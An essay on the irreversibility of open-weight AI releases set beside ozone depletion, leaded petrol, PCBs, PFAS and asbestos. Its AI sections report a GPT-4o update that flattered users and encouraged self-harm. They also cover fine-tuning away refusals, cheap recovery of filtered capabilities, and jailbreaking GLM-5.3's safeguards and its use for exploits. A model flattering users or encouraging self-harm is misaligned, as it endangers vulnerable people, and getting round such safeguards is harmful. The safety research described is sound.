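A company can withdraw a closed model in hours. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and which OpenAI had no way to recall.

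Anthropic had to withdraw two models even faster. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on the afternoon of 12 June barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it had to disable both models for all customers. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that the company restored access at the start of July.

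The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but people who prefer the flawed one will keep it. Websites can stop offering the model, which makes it harder to find without affecting copies people already have.

Computing power is a more useful constraint, because the largest models need expensive chips. Most users rent those chips, and a hosting company can refuse a customer. But the rent discourages few people. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

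Old models also fall out of use. Few people would now choose Llama 2 for demanding work, since its largest version scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. But an old model keeps all its abilities. If it can break into a certain program, it can do so until someone fixes the program. The danger therefore fades only as defences improve, which may take weeks for a web browser and many years for immunity to a disease.

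### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Since developers cannot fix copies that others hold, several groups have tried to make models safe before release. The usual method is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training. Researchers have therefore tried to keep models from ever learning the dangerous material.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted a model that didn't know the biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they tested for this knowledge with harmless questions on related subjects. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, about 8% of those in the main training set. The strictest version of the filter discarded them all. A gentler version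 used a second AI model to decide which suspect documents to discard in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could. But they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, so filtering offers less protection if a model can search the internet.

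In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing single tokens from training data with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After token removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The figure was about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. Both methods worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because the models that people worry about are far larger than these.

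Filtering removes a subject from a model's training data, but it doesn't train the model against learning that subject later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added this by regularly adjusting the model during training so that it predicted medical text less well. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The stronger safeguard therefore took about twenty times as much text to undo, but that was still only about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training, which was roughly 20 billion tokens.

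Abilities removed by filtering a model's training data can also be restored for little money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, leaving out proteins from viruses. This made the larger models noticeably worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but they stayed about as good with other proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

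The results of filtering also vary by subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole fields of science and poorly for narrow topics or for attitudes such as toxicity. Filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

These methods are worth using because they take few resources and may stop people who lack skill, data or patience. They are much weaker protection against a capable group. The safeguard in a released copy also stays the same, while methods of defeating it keep improving.

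### The case for releasing anyway

Many supporters of open weights see it as an advantage that nobody can recall them. A government order cut off Anthropic's customers from two models in an afternoon, and no government could do that to people who held their own copies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes this case against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

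Open weights also help safety research. Outsiders need the weights to study how a model works, and AISI relies on open-weight models for some of its own research.

GLM-5.3, which can carry out complete cyberattacks without human help, was a hard test of the argument that open release helps defenders. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model, then published them under a licence that permits almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) agree that the model can help defenders. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, and they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64%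 to 100% of simulated attempts.

Defenders also need time to act on what they find. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use repairs Mozilla had published for Firefox to build working attacks before users received the repairs, with about $1,000 of computing power. Repairs made old computer worms harmless, but here publishing the repair gave the attacker a head start. Z.ai cannot withdraw GLM-5.3, but Mozilla can deliver repairs sooner after publishing them.

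Another argument is that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical problems in biology, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models. But open-weight models from two Chinese companies did about as well, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept very little from anyone planning harm.

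This argument is sound for a model that matches what people can already download, but it does not justify releasing the first model to reach a dangerous level. It can also justify a long series of small increases in risk if each developer compares a new model only with the latest release. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers would weigh the added risk against the added benefit and suspend a release if the model crosses a red line. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after release, people other than its developer have to deal with the danger.

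A developer can sell access to a model over the internet before publishing its weights. Waiting has the value that Arrow and Fisher described, because the developer can still withdraw the model while learning how people use it. But closed models keep improving in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind them when its weights came out, and would have been about eight months behind after a six-month wait.

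## Harms that faded when their source stopped: ozone depletion and leaded petrol

People cannot retrieve a gas from the air, just as they cannot retrieve a file from strangers' computers. But a gas doesn't copy itself, and sunlight and chemical reactions break many gases down. If people stop releasing such a gas, the amount in the air shrinks without further effort, which is why the ozone layer is recovering. The lead in people's blood also fell quickly once countries took lead out of petrol, although the lead in their soil did not.

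The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped cause both problems. Working for General Motors in 1921, he found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. In 1928 his team developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a coolant for refrigerators, which until then had used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide that could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

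### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, between roughly 15 and 30 km up, where sunlight continually splits ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which then join other oxygen molecules to form ozone.

Over several years, winds carry CFCs up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break off their chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in a cycle:

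$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The cycle turns an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can repeat the cycle, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Eventually the chlorine forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, which sinks into the lower atmosphere and falls in rain.

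Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air there, and the air gets cold enough for clouds to form even in the very dry stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from its stable compounds. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys most of the ozone at the altitude of the clouds within weeks.

The gases that supply the chlorine last for very different lengths of time in the atmosphere. The half-lives below follow from standard estimates of their lifetimes.

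| Gas | Main use | Half-life | Left 50 years after releases stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators, car air conditioning, spray cans | 71 years | 61% |
| CFC-11 | Foam, spray cans | 36 years | 38% |
| Carbon tetrachloride | Solvent, raw material for other chemicals | 21 years | 19% |
| HCFC-22 | Substitute refrigerant | 8 years | 2% |
| Methyl chloroform | Cleaning metal parts | 3.5 years | practically nothing |

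Much of the CFC-12 already in the air will still be there after the people who released it have died. The ozone layer can recover sooner because chlorine only has to fall to its 1980 level, from before the hole appeared, and the short-lived gases disappear first. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, so the layer thickens as chlorine falls, with no sign of the hysteresis that can keep a lake murky after the pollution stops.

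### From the warning to the treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy ozone. They drew on measurements by James Lovelock, which implied that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the air. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss, and manufacturers argued that the theory was unproven. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew, and world production was rising again by the mid-1980s.

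Scientists first observed a large loss over Antarctica, where nobody had predicted one. In 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their research station there had fallen by about a third in a decade. A NASA satellite had recorded similar values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still flying aircraft into the ozone hole to confirm that chlorine was the cause. The treaty required rich countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which was too little. If releases stay constant, the amount of CFC-12 in the air levels off at about a hundred years' worth of releases. Halving releases would have lowered that level to fifty years' worth at the 1987 rate, but the air then held only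 about twenty, so the amount would have kept growing for decades.

The treaty worked because governments could tighten it. Its members review the science at least every four years and can vote to speed up cuts to chemicals already listed. The vote binds every member without a new agreement to ratify. In 1990 they decided to end CFC production. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. By 2022 governments had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

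The substitutes needed replacing too. Manufacturers first turned to HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then to HFCs, which do almost none but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### The ozone layer in 2026

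The ozone hole was much larger in 2026 than in 2025. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in about a decade and the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 9.6 million square miles over the peak weeks, up from 7.2 million the year before.

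NOAA attributes the hole's growth of a third in one year to an unusually large polar vortex, which weak weather systems lower in the atmosphere had not broken up. Chlorine cannot account for so large a change in a year. With as much chlorine as in 2000, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger. It was also shallower than the record holes of ten or twenty years ago, so more ozone remained inside it.

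Weather can hide or exaggerate recovery in any single year, so scientists need a better test than the size of the hole. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compared satellite records with models of how ozone should change, by month and height, as chlorine declines. The pattern observed since 2005 matched the expected one well. This is stronger evidence that the treaty is responsible for the recovery than one good year like 2025.

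The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if countries keep to their current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 over the rest of the world. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

### Leaks and illegal production

Recovery also depends on somebody noticing when the source starts again. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than expected, which implied that someone was making it illegally. Other scientists traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that the extra gas had so far done very little harm. But recovery would be delayed by about two years if factories had been putting most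 of the gas into foam, which releases it slowly, and took ten years to stop.

Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. A similar violation could then continue longer before anyone found it.

A larger problem is that the treaty lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. In the 1990s the treaty's advisers expected this use to decline and estimated that only 0.5% of production would leak. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leaks at 3.6% for most feedstocks and 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride. Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Some feedstocks go into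 plastics for electric car batteries, and others into the refrigerants that are replacing HFCs.

Reimann and colleagues projected these emissions to 2100. If leaks continue at the current rate, chlorine and bromine above the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066, a delay of seven years (range 6 to 11). The Antarctic recovery date is also 2066, but only by coincidence. Ozone outside the polar regions should recover well before chlorine returns to its 1980 level, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone.

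Ending all the leaks would bring the date forward only to 2065. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes from factories leaking more than the 0.5% that advisers once thought a well-run plant could achieve. Governments could require factories to meet that standard without banning feedstocks, and doing so would also help the climate. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* compares the warming effect of these emissions by mid-century to that of France's current carbon dioxide emissions. But when the treaty's members met in November 2025, they postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on environmental talks.

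### Leaded petrol

Experts warned about leaded petrol almost as soon as it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill, some delirious, at a New Jersey refinery making the additive, tetraethyl lead. Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public as well. Henderson predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the harm.

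The US Surgeon General held a conference in 1925, and sales of leaded petrol stopped while a committee investigated. The committee had about seven months and studied drivers and garage workers, who showed no obvious signs of poisoning. It found no good grounds for a ban but urged the government to keep studying the question. Instead, the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that some lead in the body was natural and that the amounts in ordinary people were harmless.

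This history fits the Collingridge dilemma poorly, because the warnings came while the technology was still easy to change. Midgley knew that ethanol also prevented knocking, though engines needed far more of it and General Motors could not patent it. In 1925 nobody had a way to measure slow harm to millions of people, and the companies selling the additive had no reason to look for one.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had built an exceptionally clean laboratory to measure lead in ancient rocks, estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. This undermined Kehoe's argument, because the level he had considered natural was the result of widespread contamination.

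Clean-air law then gave carmakers a reason to want unleaded petrol. To meet American limits on other pollutants, they fitted new cars with catalytic converters, which lead quickly ruins. Even General Motors, which had brought leaded petrol to market, now needed unleaded fuel. From 1974 large filling stations had to sell it, and regulators also began to cut the lead in ordinary petrol to protect people's health.

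Blood lead fell faster than many people had expected. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that the average American's level dropped by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. In 1994, James Pirkle and colleagues found that the average had fallen from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 in 1988–1991. Food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder over the same period, so petrol was not the only reason. But blood lead also fell in other countries as they removed lead from petrol.

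Poorer countries took much longer to stop using leaded petrol. More than a hundred still used it in 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign against it. The campaign had no binding treaty and relied on showing governments that their cars and refineries did not need lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

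### The lead that stayed

Lead is an element, so it doesn't break down and can only move elsewhere. Half of the lead in a person's blood leaves in about a month, which explains the quick recovery once exposure fell. Some goes into bone, where its half-life is a decade or more, and can return to the blood in pregnancy or old age.

Lead in soil can remain near the surface for centuries, and traffic and wind stir the old dust back into the air. Eléonore Resongles and colleagues reported in 2021 that up to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles still came from leaded petrol, about two decades after Britain banned the fuel. The air is far cleaner than in the 1980s, but the remaining lead is declining slowly.

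Soil contamination is the clearest example of harm from leaded petrol that is permanent in the weaker sense, because it is so expensive to reverse. In 2024 Gabriel Filippelli and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of American homes have soil with more lead than the government's new screening level of 200 parts per million. Digging out and replacing that soil could cost more than $1 trillion. Covering it with clean soil would be much cheaper and would reduce children's exposure, but would leave the lead in place. Old paint and industry also contaminated the soil, so petrol accounts for only part of the cost.

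People exposed as children have not fully recovered either. Aaron Reuben and colleagues followed a group of New Zealanders born in 1972 and 1973, when the country's petrol contained a lot of lead. Each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood at age 11 was associated with an IQ about 1.6 points lower at age 38. Rich and poor children in the group had similar lead levels, so poverty is an unlikely explanation.

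Removing the lead afterwards does not seem to repair this damage. In a trial of 780 young children, reported in 2001, Walter Rogan and colleagues found that a drug that draws lead out of the body lowered the children's blood lead but did not improve their scores on tests of thinking or behaviour. The population can still recover as later generations grow up with little lead in their blood, even though many of the people already harmed never will.

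### Why these harms faded

Natural removal mattered most in both cases. Chlorine leaves the stratosphere and lead leaves the blood without any clean-up, so people only had to stop adding more. Where removal is very slow, as with lead in soil or carbon dioxide in the air, stopping the source prevents further damage but leaves most of what has already built up.

The sources were also easy to find. CFCs came from known factories, and refineries added lead to petrol before it reached millions of cars. Regulators could change the product without persuading each driver or refrigerator owner. But a concentrated industry can organise to protect its market, as the lead industry did for decades. By the 2000s one company, Innospec, made nearly all the lead additive for cars. In 2010 it pleaded guilty to charges over bribes to officials in Iraq and Indonesia, which were meant to protect its sales there.

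Substitutes weakened that resistance. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them, and it expected to sell the replacements. Refiners could improve petrol without lead. Drivers and refrigerator owners barely noticed the changes. Substitutes have been harder to find for a few uses. In July 2026 the treaty's members were still discussing halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas used in airliners, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

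Some substitutes caused new problems. HFCs warmed the climate, and MTBE, an additive that some American refiners used instead of lead, contaminated groundwater. People could correct these mistakes too, but only if they kept measuring the replacements' effects.

Both campaigns depended on measurement. Politicians could see from a blood test how much lead was in local children, and instruments at a few research stations could show whether the ozone layer was thinning. Lead was causing harm long before anyone could measure that harm reliably, and the lack of reliable measurement probably delayed action more than any shortage of alternatives did.

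Ozone depletion needed a treaty, but leaded petrol did not, because a country that removes lead from petrol protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing. A country that gives up CFCs shares the benefit with everyone and may lose business to countries that continue. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in CFCs with those that stayed out. It also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined after governments created the fund, and eventually every country did.

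The fund is still large. Governments last agreed to provide nearly $1 billion, although the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, notes that countries had left much of the money unused. Its *Issues for discussion* (2026), a note for the treaty's November meeting, gives an estimated need of $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, mostly for replacing HFCs. Developing countries, which receive the money, have a say in how it is spent because they hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's committee. Enforcement remains imperfect, and in 2026 African governments and a group including Canada and the European Union both proposed stronger licensing to prevent illegal trade.

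### The cost of acting later

Several groups have modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol. In a 2009 study, Paul Newman and colleagues assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere changes little until the 2050s, then almost disappears within about five years because the air has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes.

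Newman and colleagues' scenario is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody would have cut production even as sunburn became a serious danger in most of the world. But damage would have been noticeable much earlier. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011.

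The more realistic alternative is that governments would have acted later. Suppose that factories release the same amount of a gas each year, that its half-life is 70 years, and that the air already holds twenty years' worth of emissions. If the factories run for another ten years, the amount in the air grows to nearly 28 years' worth, and after they stop it takes about 33 years to fall back to twenty. A ten-year delay therefore postpones recovery by about 43 years. With a half-life of 36 years, like that of CFC-11, the same delay postpones it by about 23. If production is growing, recovery is postponed even longer.

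By this reckoning, a treaty in 1997 instead of 1987 could have delayed the recovery of Antarctic ozone until near the end of this century or later, after most people alive when the hole appeared had died. The ozone loss would still have been chemically reversible, but it would have counted as permanent on the scale of a human lifetime.

The delay was much longer for leaded petrol, which harmed people instead of the atmosphere. Unleaded petrol reached most American filling stations half a century after the 1925 conference. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or about 2.6 each.

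## Harms that outlast their source: PCBs, PFAS, asbestos and carbon dioxide

Governments began restricting polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of oily industrial chemicals, in the 1970s, around the time they began taking lead out of petrol. PCBs have declined far more slowly than the lead in people's blood, and some killer whales still carry enough to threaten their ability to breed. PFAS (the "forever chemicals" in products such as non-stick pans), asbestos and carbon dioxide would also remain for generations even if people stopped producing them tomorrow. Asbestos would be much easier to clean up than PFAS, which are now found in rain, because most of it stays in buildings.

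### PCBs in killer whales

A PCB molecule has two joined carbon rings with chlorine atoms attached. Heat, acids and most bacteria have little effect on it, especially if it has many chlorine atoms. This stability made PCBs useful as insulating fluids in electrical equipment, and manufacturers also put them in paints and sealants. *Predicting global killer whale population collapse from PCB pollution* (Desforges, Hall and colleagues, 2018) puts total production between 1930 and 1993 at 1 to 1.5 million tonnes, about half of it in the United States.

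PCBs dissolve much more readily in fat than in water, so animals that swallow them keep most of them. The chemicals become more concentrated as fish eat plankton, seals eat fish, and killer whales eat seals. In an illustrative food chain from Desforges and colleagues, the concentration in fat rises a millionfold from plankton to whales. An animal's diet can therefore affect its PCB load more than its location does. Off western Canada, Bigg's killer whales, which eat marine mammals, carry 10 to 20 times as much PCB as whales that eat fish along the same coast.

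A mother also passes PCBs to her calf, first in the womb and then in her milk, so the chemicals outlast the animal that swallowed them. This lowers the mother's own load, so females usually carry less than males. In the most polluted populations, such as those around Britain and the Strait of Gibraltar, females often carry no less than males, which suggests that few of them are raising calves.

The bans reduced contamination mainly in their first decades, and PCBs in the whales most at risk have since stayed at harmful levels. Mongabay's *Largely banned industrial chemicals could wipe out killer whales, study warns* (2018) quotes the chemist Crispin Halsall, who expects most PCBs to end up in the soils of the northern hemisphere or in ocean sediments. Until then, they keep moving between air, water and living things.

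Old equipment also still leaks PCBs. The bans stopped new production, but a 2016 United Nations assessment estimated that more than 80% of PCB stocks still had to be destroyed. The Stockholm Convention gave countries until 2025 to stop using equipment that contains PCBs and until 2028 to dispose of the waste safely. Desforges and colleagues expected many countries to miss these deadlines.

Desforges and colleagues estimated what PCBs would do to killer whale populations over the next century by simulating individual whales. Each one takes in PCBs from its mother and then from its food. The amount in its body affects its resistance to disease and, if it is female, its calves' chance of survival.

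| Population | PCBs in blubber (mg per kg of fat) | Modelled change over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group without PCBs | 0 | Grows by 141% |
| Norway, northern residents of Canada | 5–14 | Roughly doubles |
| Iceland, Faroe Islands | 14–41 | Grows by about 40% |
| Southern residents of Canada | 28–83 | Shrinks by about 15% |
| Japan, Brazil, Strait of Gibraltar, Britain | Above 40 | Heads towards collapse |

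Killer whales breed so slowly that a difference of about one percentage point a year is enough to turn growth into decline. The unexposed population grows by about 0.9% a year, while the southern residents shrink by about 0.2%.

Ten of the 19 populations in the study failed to grow in the model. The forecast looks too pessimistic for at least one of them, Bigg's killer whales, which the model predicts will collapse. Canadian surveys found that their numbers were rising in the 2010s, when seals were plentiful. The forecast for Britain is easier to believe. The small group off the west coast has not produced a known calf since monitoring began in the early 1990s. One of its females, which died in 2016, had an extremely high level of PCBs and had apparently never bred. If the group dies out, pollution that is slow to clear will have led to the permanent loss of a population.

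### Why PFAS don't break down

PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are thousands of synthetic chemicals with at least one carbon atom bonded to two or three fluorine atoms. They repel water and grease, and companies use them in waterproof clothing, food packaging and firefighting foam.

The carbon-fluorine bond is the strongest single bond that carbon commonly forms, and breaking it takes about 485 kilojoules per mole, compared with roughly 330 for a carbon-chlorine bond. The fluorine atoms also fit tightly around the carbon chain and shield it from attack. Almost nothing in nature contains as many of these bonds as PFAS do, so few microbes have enzymes that can break them. Many PFAS do partly break down, but usually into smaller PFAS, above all the perfluoroalkyl acids (PFAAs), which don't break down further. A PFAS that seems to disappear may therefore only have turned into a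 more durable one.

*Outside the Safe Operating Space of a New Planetary Boundary* (Cousins, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) compares levels of four PFAAs, measured in rain and snow around the world since 2010, with the strictest guidelines for drinking water. In June 2022 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised that drinking water contain no more than 0.004 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per litre of one of them, PFOA. The lowest typical PFOA level, from the Tibetan Plateau, was 0.055 nanograms per litre, about 14 times the advised maximum.

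This comparison depends heavily on the guideline. West Virginia once used a value for PFOA of 150,000 nanograms per litre, 37.5 million times the 2022 figure of 0.004, which most laboratories could not even detect. Regulators lowered their limits as evidence accumulated that PFAS weaken children's response to vaccines. *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* gives the binding American limit as 4 nanograms per litre, a thousand times the 2022 figure. Tibetan rain contains about a seventieth of that limit. Cousins and colleagues say that they chose the strictest values and do not judge which guideline has the best evidence. Their finding that PFAS have reached even Tibet and Antarctica does not depend on any guideline.

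The Dutch government discovered how far PFAS had spread when it tried to regulate them. In 2018 it set a limit of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram each for the PFAS compounds PFOA and PFOS in soil that builders wanted to move. Ordinary soil often contained more than that, because PFAS fall with the rain. The rule stopped 70% of building projects that involved moving soil. After builders protested, the government relaxed it.

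Sea spray carries PFAAs from the oceans back to land, because the chemicals gather at the surface of bubbles and enter the air when the bubbles burst. Scientists used to expect them to stay in the oceans and become more dilute over decades. Because of this return to land, Cousins and colleagues call the levels in rain "practically irreversible". They expect rain and fresh water to take decades to approach the low levels that the strictest guidelines require, although 3M, one of the main manufacturers, phased out PFOA and PFOS around 2002.

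### What it would cost to remove PFAS

Water companies can remove PFAS from drinking water with carbon filters, special resins or fine membranes, but removing them outside the treatment plant costs far more.

| Task | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Meet the limits for US drinking water that the EPA proposed in 2023 | $0.8–1.2 billion a year |
| Clean the European Union's worst sites and its drinking water of older PFAS, if emissions have stopped | €1.1–6 billion a year |
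| Treat nearly all PFAS in more of the EU's soil, water and waste, while emissions continue | €52–200 billion a year |
| Remove PFAAs from the whole world's environment as fast as people add them | $1–600 trillion a year |

The American figure comes from *Toxicological, Chemical, Social, and Economic Challenges Associated with PFAS*. The European figures come from *PFAS remediation across Europe* (Ling, Aubert and colleagues, 2026), and the global estimate comes from Ling (2024). The upper end of the global estimate is nearly six times the world economy. The range is so wide that the estimate is only a rough guide, but spending even the lowest amount would only stop the stock from growing.

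Ling and colleagues' central estimate is that the broader European programme would cost about €100 billion a year. The programme would cover 1,636 badly contaminated soil sites, large wastewater and drinking-water plants, sewage sludge spread on farms, and the liquid that drains from landfills. It would deal with between 3 and 50 tonnes of PFAS a year, less than 2% of what the EU emits, at a cost of €2 million to €33 million per kilogram.

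The cost is so high because the chemicals are so dilute. Collecting one gram of PFOA from rain like that on the Tibetan Plateau would require filtering about 18 million cubic metres of water, enough to fill some 7,000 Olympic swimming pools. Groundwater beneath a firefighting training ground may contain thousands of times as much per litre, so treating it is far more worthwhile.

Some of the newest PFAS are also the hardest to remove. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) has only two carbon atoms, dissolves easily in water and passes through many filters. Some of it comes from refrigerants that replaced ozone-depleting gases. According to Hans Peter Arp, one of Ling's co-authors, TFA is accumulating in forests, groundwater, food and human blood (Royal Society of Chemistry, *€200bn-a-year PFAS clean-up effort could only address less than 2% of emissions*).

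These figures are a strong reason to reduce emissions first. Ling and colleagues put the health costs of PFAS at €52–84 billion a year, and argue that Europe could therefore justify spending about €50 billion a year on alternatives and cleaner production. The reductions would have to be extremely thorough, because even small leaks are expensive to clean up. *Fluoropolymers across Their Life Cycle* considers EU factories that make 40,000–95,000 tonnes a year of fluoropolymers, the PFAS plastics used in non-stick coatings. If just 0.003% of that escaped, it would amount to 1.2–2.9 tonnes. At the paper's treatment cost of €1–10 million per kilogram, cleaning it up would cost €1.2–28 billion.

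The EU is considering a broad restriction on PFAS. Miller, Rensmo and colleagues (2026) object in *Allowing Unlimited PFAS Manufacturing Contradicts the Core Intention* that the restriction would not limit the amount of PFAS that companies may manufacture.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is easier to find than PFAS, and much of it does no harm where it is. Asbestos minerals split into very fine fibres that don't burn or rot, and builders put them in insulation, ceilings, pipes and cement roofs. Undisturbed asbestos in good condition releases few fibres. Drilling, demolition and decay release many more, and people who breathe them in may keep some in their lungs for life.

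Asbestos fibres can scar the lungs and cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs or abdomen that usually kills within a couple of years. Mesothelioma typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, so a ban takes decades to reduce the number of deaths. Suppose the same number of people are exposed each year until a ban ends all exposure, and those who fall ill do so at an even rate between 20 and 50 years later. The annual number of new cases would not begin to fall until 20 years after the ban. It would have halved after 35 years and would reach zero after 50.

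Britain's experience roughly fits this. It used the most asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s and banned the last type in 1999. Mesothelioma killed about 2,500 people a year there in the 2010s and about 2,200 in 2023. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work. Mines in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil still produce more than a million tonnes of asbestos a year.

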